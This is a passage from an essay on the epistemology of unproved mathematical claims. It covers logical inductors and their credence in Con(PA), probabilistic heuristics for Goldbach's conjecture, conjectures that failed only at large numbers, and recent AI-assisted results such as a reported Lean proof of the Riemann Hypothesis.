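A further theorem relates the remaining doubt to the length of the sentence. Let κ(U) be, roughly, the number of bits in the shortest program that prints U. Then

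P_∞(U) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(U)),

where C is a positive constant for the inductor in question. Each extra bit halves the doubt that the theorem guarantees. The actual doubt may be much larger, because the theorem sets no upper limit on it.

### Consistency over longer and longer stretches

Let C_n be the sentence "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has n or fewer symbols". Con(PA) is true if and only if every C_n is true. If PA is consistent, each C_n has a PA proof that lists every derivation of n or fewer symbols and checks that none ends in 0 = 1.

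Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, such as a tower of n tens, for which f(3) is 10^(10^10). By provability induction, the inductor's credence on day n in "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor thus comes to trust that PA has no contradictions up to proof lengths far beyond any it could check. It comes to trust any other consistent theory in the same way, including set theory, which is stronger than PA.

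A much cruder program could also do this by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. An inductor does better with inconsistent theories. If an efficient program can list inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then.

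Con(PA) is different because PA does not prove it. By non-dogmatism, the inductor's credence in it converges to a value below 1, and the theorems in *Logical Induction* do not guarantee that this value is high.

A logical inductor always keeps some credence that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually stop. But for every computable function f, its credence on day n that the program will stop within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows.

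### Why no trader closes the gap

The limiting credence in each of C_1, C_2 and so on is 1, but the credence in Con(PA) is lower. This violates the Gaifman condition, as does the credence in every other true universal claim that PA does not prove. A trader might try to profit from the gap.

Suppose the price of Con(PA) settles at $0.90 and a trader buys one share every day. After 100 days, it has gained $10 on assignments that make Con(PA) true and lost $90 on those that make it false. The deductive process never eliminates the assignments that make Con(PA) false, so the possible loss grows without limit, and the trader's strategy does not count as exploitation. Stopping after ten shares would limit the possible loss to $9, but also the possible gain to $1.

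Betting against Con(PA) works no better. Shares of not-Con(PA) settle at $0.10, so a dollar buys about ten of them, for a possible gain of about $9. The trader in the proof of non-dogmatism could gain without limit only because the price kept falling.

A cleverer plan is to buy Con(PA) for $0.90 and sell C_n for about $1, which brings in $0.10 at the start:

| Assignment of truth values | Received on Con(PA) | Paid out on C_n | Net, with the initial $0.10 |
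|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) is true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A contradiction exists with at most n symbols | 0 | 0 | $0.10 |
| A contradiction exists, but only with more than n symbols | 0 | $1 | −$0.90 |

However large n is, the proof of C_n rules out a short contradiction but leaves a longer one possible. If the trader repeats the trade each day with a larger n, its possible losses again grow without limit. To guarantee a profit, it would have to rule out contradictions of every length at once, and no finite set of theorems of PA does that.

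The criterion can be met partly because it counts assignments that are false of the ordinary numbers. Suppose we valued holdings only by what is true of those numbers. For any true sentence χ, a trader that bought a share of χ every day could never lose, and it would gain without limit unless the price approached $1. This stricter criterion would therefore force prices to approach $1 for every truth of arithmetic and $0 for every falsehood. No program can set such prices, by Tarski's theorem. The argument about θ already showed that computable credences with a coherent limit must leave some doubt of this kind.

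Someone who believes Con(PA) on other grounds can add it by conditioning. The prices P_n(χ | Con(PA)) form a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA), with the same guarantees. Credence in Con(PA) rises to 1, but the larger theory does not prove its own consistency either, so non-dogmatism now applies to that claim. Conditioning on not-Con(PA) also produces a logical inductor, which is certain that PA proves a contradiction while becoming certain of each C_n. The criterion gives no reason to prefer either reasoner, so any such reason has to come from elsewhere.

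### How confident should the reasoner be today?

All these theorems describe what happens eventually, and the criterion places no constraint on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor, even if every price is set to 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. A credence of 0.01 in Goldbach's conjecture today is therefore as compatible with the criterion as a credence of 0.99.

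No program can calculate how long one must wait for the price of a provable sentence to come within a given margin of $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin if PA proves the sentence. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while also searching, with smaller and smaller margins, for a later day on which the price was too low. If PA proves the sentence, the first search succeeds. If PA does not prove it, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. Together, the searches would decide which sentences PA proves, which no program can do.

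This is a serious limitation for Christiano's puzzle, which concerns two reasoners at an early stage. The criterion allows a credence of either 0.1 or 0.99 in U after ten confirmed instances, whoever computed them. *Logical Induction* claims only a weak solution to the related problem of old evidence. An inductor gets better over time at recognising patterns in theorems it has already seen, because traders that spot those patterns eventually join the market. This gradual improvement does not determine how much weight the inductor should give ten known cases now.

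The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one set of prices on 100 sentences, a direct search has to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments of truth values, and it may have to test a vast number of price sets each day. The inductor also has no procedure for choosing which questions to work on, so no one can tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting sequences, which no computer can run but which has helped people understand practical methods. They left open whether a small collection of simple traders would work well in a limited field.

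Betting tests are easier to apply to a finite list of statements. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes one for language models that measures the largest profit a trader can guarantee while trading at most one share in total. If a model gives a credence of 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the trader can sell half a share of each for a total of $0.60 and pay out only $0.50, for a sure profit of $0.10. Such a test can expose incoherence on a particular day, which the logical induction criterion cannot. But because the list is finite, the test does not address the step from infinitely many instances to U.

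### Shares that never pay

If PA does not decide U, a share in U will never pay out. As with the tickets on Goldbach's conjecture, paying only on proof would give the price of "PA proves U" instead. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares together. One share of U and one of not-U are worth $1 in every assignment, so their prices add up to 1 in the limit even if neither share ever pays. Provable connections also restrict the price, though they rarely fix a single number. For example, the earlier lower bound holds in the limit, so U costs at least as much as "PA does not refute U".

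Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, make two further criticisms of logical induction. One is that it ignores the connection between P(x) and "there is an x such that P(x)". This is too strong, since PA proves that each instance implies the existence claim, and the limiting prices respect that. However, the limit does not guarantee the Gaifman condition, which requires that the credence in the existence claim not exceed the credence that some number among 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies P.

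Their other criticism, that an inductor works from a theory someone else has chosen, is harder to answer. An inductor for set theory converges to probability 1 on Con(PA), while an inductor for PA does not, and the criterion does not determine which theory to use. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would prefer an account in which we come to trust formal theories because they make money in the market.

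They also propose settling bets by turning each sentence into a game between the ticket holder and an opponent. For "every n satisfies φ(n)", the opponent chooses a finite set of numbers, and the ticket pays $1 if φ holds for all of them. For "some n satisfies φ(n)", the holder chooses the finite set, and the ticket pays $1 if φ holds for at least one of them. If a sentence combines "every" and "some", the players take turns, and a computer can always settle the claim that remains at the end. They use a game because the simpler rule of valuing each ticket on day t by checking the numbers up to t works for universal claims but fails for "some number is at least as large as every number", which is true of the numbers up to any t but false of all numbers.

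A ticket on a true universal claim always pays in this game, whether or not PA proves the claim. A reasoner who is certain of every C_n but has only 0.9 credence in Con(PA) should pay the full $1 for a ticket on Con(PA), because it is certain that no opponent can choose a losing set.

For other sentences, the price depends partly on whether the holder can find an example, and not only on whether the sentence is true. In the game for "there is a last pair of twin primes", the holder has to choose a finite set of numbers and wins only if at least one of them has no twin primes beyond it. If there is a last pair but nobody knows how large it is, the holder may choose numbers that are too small and lose a bet on a true sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that the price depends on this and connect it with constructivism, the view that proving that something exists requires a way to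 produce an example.

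## What supports confidence when cases remain unchecked

A logical inductor's prices settle only in the limit, but mathematicians have to judge now how likely an unproved claim is. Gowers (2023) calls such judgements a fundamental part of research, because hard problems take a long time and it helps to know which statements are probably true before trying to prove them. For a universal claim U that may have no proof, these judgements may be all anyone ever has. They rest partly on the cases already verified and partly on estimates of how likely the remaining cases are to fail, and only the estimates directly concern infinitely many numbers.

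### Learning from cases

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya described several patterns of what he called plausible reasoning. In the simplest, A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. Since A implies B, conditioning gives

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

Confirming a surprising consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in it a lot, while confirming one that resembles many earlier successes hardly raises it. Now that computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, finding that one more even number is the sum of two primes adds almost no evidence for it.

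A different kind of consequence may give more support. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes, because one can subtract 3 and write the remaining even number as the sum of two primes. Harald Helfgott proved this three-prime statement in 2013. Another consequence is the weaker statement about numbers with an odd number of prime factors, which GPT-6 Astra proved. According to 凤凰网, it goes back to a 2018 question on MathOverflow, and Alexander Mangerel had already proved it in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Someone who had a credence of 0.95 in Goldbach's conjecture and 0.99 in the weaker statement should have raised their credence in the conjecture to 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, on hearing of the full proof of the weaker statement.

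Pólya also relied on checked cases alone. In 1919 he found that, for every n he tried from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n had an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. He conjectured that this always holds. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), treats this as an unusually pure example of enumerative induction, the inference from every case checked so far to every case. Pólya thought that such checks give mathematicians the confidence to attempt a difficult proof.

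### Every number that anyone checks is small

In *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, Alan Baker (2007) had earlier denied that these checks give any support at all. He argued that we can only check numbers short enough to write down, so every sample comes from the very beginning of the number line. This biases the sample, because a number's size affects its properties. For instance, no number from 200 to 300 has more than eight prime factors, and primes and squares become rarer as numbers get larger. The sample is also a vanishingly small part of an infinite domain.

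Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, illustrates this worry with a comparison. Someone who knew no trigonometry might test sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 at 4 × 10¹⁸ angles drawn at random. Most people would find that more convincing than the same number of checks of Goldbach's conjecture, all made at the low end of the natural numbers. Drawing natural numbers at random would not fix the problem, because a draw that gave every number the same chance would be de Finetti's lottery, in which the winner is certain to be larger than any number we name.

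Still, Baker's 2007 conclusion is too strong. A successful check supports a conjecture unless a false conjecture was certain to pass it, and many false conjectures fail early. The strength of that support depends on how large one expects the first counterexample to be. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in U and thinks that, if U is false, the first counterexample has more than d digits with probability 1/d. Checking every number of up to 19 digits then raises the credence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/19), or 0.95. If the probability is instead 1 / (1 + log₁₀ d), which makes very large counterexamples much more likely, the same checks raise the credence only to 0.70. Checking a million times further, to 25 digits, would add just 0.01 in either case. A sceptic about small numbers has the second kind of expectation, or a more extreme version of it.

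Baker still thinks the sample is biased, but he now holds that the bias often helps. A supposed limit on human strength is better supported if a thousand professional athletes all fall within it than if a thousand people picked at random do. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 resemble the athletes. They include the smallest prime, the smallest perfect number and many other extreme cases, where general claims tend to fail. They also combine properties in ways that are rare among larger numbers. For example, 144 is the only square in the Fibonacci sequence apart from 0 and 1.

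Mathematicians' habits fit this view. They test the smallest numbers first and work upwards, and they rarely test a random selection below a million, even when that would be easy. Baker grants that convenience explains much of this, so these habits are weak evidence for his view. He also allows exceptions. The claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319, and one could have expected a counterexample, because larger numbers have more cubes below them to choose from.

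### Conjectures that failed late

C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's conjecture fails somewhere below e⁸³², a number with more than 360 digits. Baker reports that Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980. Two other well-known conjectures held for even longer.

Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that a certain running total stays below √n in absolute value for all n > 1. The total adds 1 for each number up to n that is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 for each that is a product of an odd number of different primes, and skips numbers with a repeated prime factor. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample.

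The other concerns the logarithmic integral li(x), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. At one million it gives about 130 too many, and it overestimates the count everywhere anyone has checked. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, citing Jan Büthe, puts the extent of that checking at 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the error changes sign infinitely often. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, gave the first bound on where the first sign change occurs, e^(e^(e^79)). Later work has lowered it enormously.

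| Claim | Holds at least up to | Where it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens' conjecture | 10¹⁶ | below e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) |
| li(x) exceeds the number of primes up to x | 10¹⁹ | below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

These failures have the same cause. In each case, a suitably scaled error behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and the claim fails where enough waves peak together. Each wave repeats in the logarithm of n, so reaching its next cycle means multiplying n by a fixed factor. Even the check up to 10¹⁹ covers only about a hundred cycles of the slowest wave. Randomly sampling larger numbers would not have helped much. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994, on standard assumptions about the zeros, that li(x) is too small for only about 26 in every 100 million numbers,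 measured on a logarithmic scale.

Theory was a better guide to Pólya's conjecture than checking cases. Before Haselgrove disproved it, mathematicians knew that the conjecture would require exact numerical relations among the zeros, which they thought unlikely. Small numbers are a severe test of a claim about kinds of number, such as squares or primes, but they can be an easy test of a claim about a slowly changing total. To tell which sort of test they provide, one needs some idea of how likely the claim is to fail at larger numbers.

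### How many ways an even number splits

A contributor to AskPhilosophers, where philosophers answer questions from the public, makes Baker's original complaint about the checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture and concludes that an argument from probability has to replace them. Mathematicians have long had such an argument. It uses the prime number theorem, according to which about one in every ln n numbers near a large number n is prime.

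An even number n splits into two positive whole numbers in n/2 ways, ignoring order. If each part has a chance of about 1/ln n of being prime, and the two chances are independent, both parts are prime with probability 1/(ln n)². The expected number of splits into two primes is then

n / (2 (ln n)²).

This crude figure ignores divisibility. If n is even, its two parts are both even or both odd, which doubles the chance that both are prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, one part is more likely to spoil the split by being a multiple of 3, and the estimate falls by a quarter. There is a similar but smaller correction for each larger prime. For powers of ten, the corrections together multiply the crude figure by about 1.76:

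| n | Crude estimate | Corrected for divisibility | Actual number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 104 | 127 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 4,610 | 5,402 |
| 100,000,000 | 147,000 | 259,000 | 291,400 |

The corrected figures are still low, mainly because the calculation treats small numbers as no more likely to be prime than n. The corrections multiply the crude estimate by at least 1.32 for every even n, so the crude estimate is conservative.

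Goldbach's conjecture fails at n only if none of the splits works. With n/2 independent chances of 1/(ln n)² each, the probability of that is about e^(−n / (2 (ln n)²)). At n = 4 × 10¹⁸ the exponent is about −1.09 × 10¹⁵. To get the expected number of exceptions beyond the checked range, one adds these probabilities over all larger even numbers. The terms shrink so fast that the infinite sum is finite and tiny:

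| Checked up to | Expected number of later exceptions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ | less than 10 to the power of −470 trillion |

The probability of at least one exception is at most the expected number of exceptions. Calculating that number by adding the expectations for each even number assumes that the splits of each number are independent of one another, but not that different even numbers are.

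Probability estimates can count against a claim that has passed every test. Pierre de Fermat believed that 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is always prime, and it is for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. But the next value has ten digits, and an odd number of that size has about a 1 in 11 chance of being prime. The chance roughly halves with each later value. The five successes were therefore poor grounds for expecting a sixth, and Leonhard Euler found that the next value is divisible by 641.

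Nobody should have a credence of 1 − 10^(−470 trillion) in Goldbach's conjecture. The primes are not random, and the figure is only as reliable as the assumption that they behave as if they were. Let M be the claim that the random model is accurate enough to rule out exceptions in the way just described. Then P(U) is at least P(M), less a negligible amount. Someone with a credence of 0.97 in M should have at least 0.97 in Goldbach's conjecture, and checking the sum further would not change that. The remaining 0.03 allows for an unknown pattern in the primes that prevents some large even number from being the sum of two primes.

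Such patterns exist. The crude estimate also predicts about 2,620 splits for 1,000,001, but that number has at most one, because an odd number can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2. Mathematicians have allowed for this effect of divisibility by 2, and the corrections for larger primes cannot change the estimate as drastically because they soon become very small. The remaining doubt is whether mathematicians have missed some other pattern.

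### What the estimate does for the stronger reasoner

In the earlier numerical example, a more powerful reasoner who knew a thousand instances still had a credence of 0.1 in U, because the 0.9 credence in an exception shifted to larger numbers. The estimate makes that shift hard to defend for Goldbach's conjecture. A reasoner who has checked up to 10,000 and has a credence of 0.9 in a later exception must also have a credence of about 0.9 that the random model is wrong in a way that shows up only beyond 10,000.

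The reasoner can reach this conclusion without being surprised by any instance. The sum starts at the first number it has not checked, whether it learned the earlier cases yesterday or has always known them, and the sum shrinks as it checks further. A stronger reasoner therefore has more reason for confidence than a weaker one, though Christiano's example seemed to show otherwise. The problem of old evidence returns only in judging the model M, because the actual counts of splits support M, but a reasoner who already knew them can't condition on them.

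Con(PA) has no comparable support. Its instances concern derivations in PA, and there is no obvious random model for the last line of a derivation. Derivations aren't independent of one another, because they all follow the same rules of inference. If each had the same small independent chance of ending in 0 = 1, a contradiction would be certain, since there are infinitely many derivations. Confidence in Con(PA) therefore has to come from the truth of the axioms or from a proof like Gentzen's.

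The sum also assumes countable additivity. It covers only the ordinary numbers, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in nonstandard counterexamples can accept every figure in the table without changing that credence. The estimate can persuade only people who, like mathematicians, take the claim to be about the ordinary numbers and reason accordingly.

Its main advantage is that it does not depend on whether U has a proof. Pruss (2018), in *Provability and numerical experiments*, argues that the computer checks are significant evidence that Goldbach's conjecture is true but do not seem to be significant evidence that it can be proved. This is nearly right, though the checks can slightly raise the credence in a proof. The earlier reasoner had credences of 0.6 that PA proves the conjecture, 0.3 that it is independent and 0.1 that PA refutes it. Evidence that removes almost all of the 0.1 raises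 the other two figures to about 0.67 and 0.33. The odds between "provable" and "true but independent" are still 2 to 1, and no amount of checking or estimate of this kind changes them.

### The presumption of independence

Arguments like the one for Goldbach's conjecture are common in number theory, but they have no agreed rules. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to find some. The principle is to treat two quantities, X and Y, as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, so that the estimate for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. Unlike a proof, this estimate can always be revised if someone points out a connection between X and Y. Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the principle in almost the same form in 2012.

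A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. In the Goldbach example, the quantity is the number of ways to split n into two primes. Given only the prime number theorem, the estimator would return the crude figure, and each of the arguments about divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 would change that figure. Unlike an experiment, the estimator never counts any splits.

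Pólya's conjecture is one example of why the presumption needs correcting. Baker gives the heuristic argument for it. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors (one), and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd number of factors should be ahead. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, so the argument predicts a lead of roughly that size, but the actual lead is about 500. Many more composites have an even number of factors than an odd number, which cancels almost the whole effect of the primes and leaves a lead small enough for the waves to overturn.

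Fermat's last theorem is another example. The theorem is that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if k is greater than 2. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for it in 1971, long before Andrew Wiles proved it. Near bᵏ, about one number in k × b^(k−1) is a kth power. For each b there are b choices of a up to b, so if the sums are kth powers only by chance, the expected number of solutions with that b is roughly b^(2−k)/k. For k = 4, the total over all b is finite, so a search that finds no small solutions is good evidence that there are none. For k = 3, the expected number is proportional to 1/b, and the total grows without limit. The heuristic therefore predicts infinitely many solutions in cubes, although Euler had argued in the eighteenth century that there are none. The calculation leaves out the structure of the equation, which prevents them.

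Christiano and colleagues' main open question is whether any estimator can formalise the valid uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. Someone who mentions only the connections that lower an estimate may push it far from the truth without saying anything false, a danger similar to the one Demski found in reasoners that condition on theorems. There is no general guarantee that the harm will be small, but it could only be small in the Goldbach case, because applying the correction for evenness and every correction that lowers the estimate, but no others, still leaves it above the crude figure.

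Eric Neyman's dissertation, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), took up the problem under the name "deductive estimation". It treats the arguments like a group of experts whose opinions the estimator has to combine, and notes how little earlier work had tried to formalise the rules. In 2025, Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, turned part of the problem into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that turn each string of 3n bits into another. The conjecture concerns whether such a circuit ever turns a string ending in n zeros into another such string. A random circuit should do so for about 2ⁿ strings, so a circuit that never does would be an enormous coincidence unless its structure explains it. The conjecture is that some fast program can verify a fairly short explanation for every circuit that never does this, but accepts no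 explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

The conjecture concerns finite claims, but it expresses a belief behind much of this reasoning, that improbable patterns have reasons. If that belief is right, then when a universal claim holds in every case checked although its random model predicts failure, there is probably a reason. A claim like Goldbach's, whose model predicts success, could be true for no further reason, and then there might be nothing to base a proof on.

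### Conjectures that mathematicians settled in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers: for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis therefore has the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture, since the claim can be checked for one number at a time.

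On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof are correct. Formal proofs based on set theory show that two of these checkers never accept an invalid proof. Trust in the result therefore depends partly on trust in set theory, whose consistency is also only partly checked. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also covers the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions. G. H. Hardy and Littlewood showed in 1924 that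 if this generalised hypothesis holds, Goldbach's conjecture has at most about √X exceptions up to X. That bound is now a theorem, but it is far weaker than the heuristic estimate that there are almost certainly no exceptions.

Most mathematicians expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true. Improbable Research's *How Mathematicians wonder* (2012) quotes Ricardo Pérez Marco on an "overwhelming opinion in favor of it", and Scientific American's *Do you think the Riemann Hypothesis is true?* reports that most agreed with Riemann. A few were less sure, and *guess which way* (2024), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, named it as a problem where it was unclear which answer to guess. None of these opinions includes a numerical probability, so we can't score them as we would weather forecasts.

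People were much worse at predicting when a proof would come. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. This is the gap Pruss describes. The more than 12 trillion zeros found on the critical line were good reason to think the hypothesis true, but they did not show how to prove it or how long that would take.

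The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. An AI-assisted search found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Decades without a counterexample were therefore weaker evidence than they looked, because most of the searching had never come close to one.

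Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved this. No single arrangement of points could have disproved it, because the conjecture is about growth as n increases. Checking small arrangements was a poor test for the same reason checking small numbers was a poor test of Pólya's conjecture.

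One success and two failures are too few to measure how reliable mathematicians' confidence is, and choosing cases by fame biases the sample. A better test would count how many of the results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 matched experts' expectations. Each manuscript solves a well-known open problem, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Even that sample would be biased, since it contains only problems that AI could solve. Yudkowsky thought the Riemann hypothesis was less open to this objection, because people had named it in advance as a milestone.

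A further kind of selection affects every such record. Suppose that of a hundred universal claims, PA proves 60, refutes 20 and leaves 20 independent. Once people have found every proof and counterexample, 75 per cent of the settled claims will be true. But the independent claims are all true too, so 80 per cent of the whole hundred are true. In practice the unsettled claims would also include some false ones like Mertens' conjecture, whose first counterexample may be too large for anyone to reach, and we cannot use the record of settled cases to tell these from the truths that PA cannot prove.
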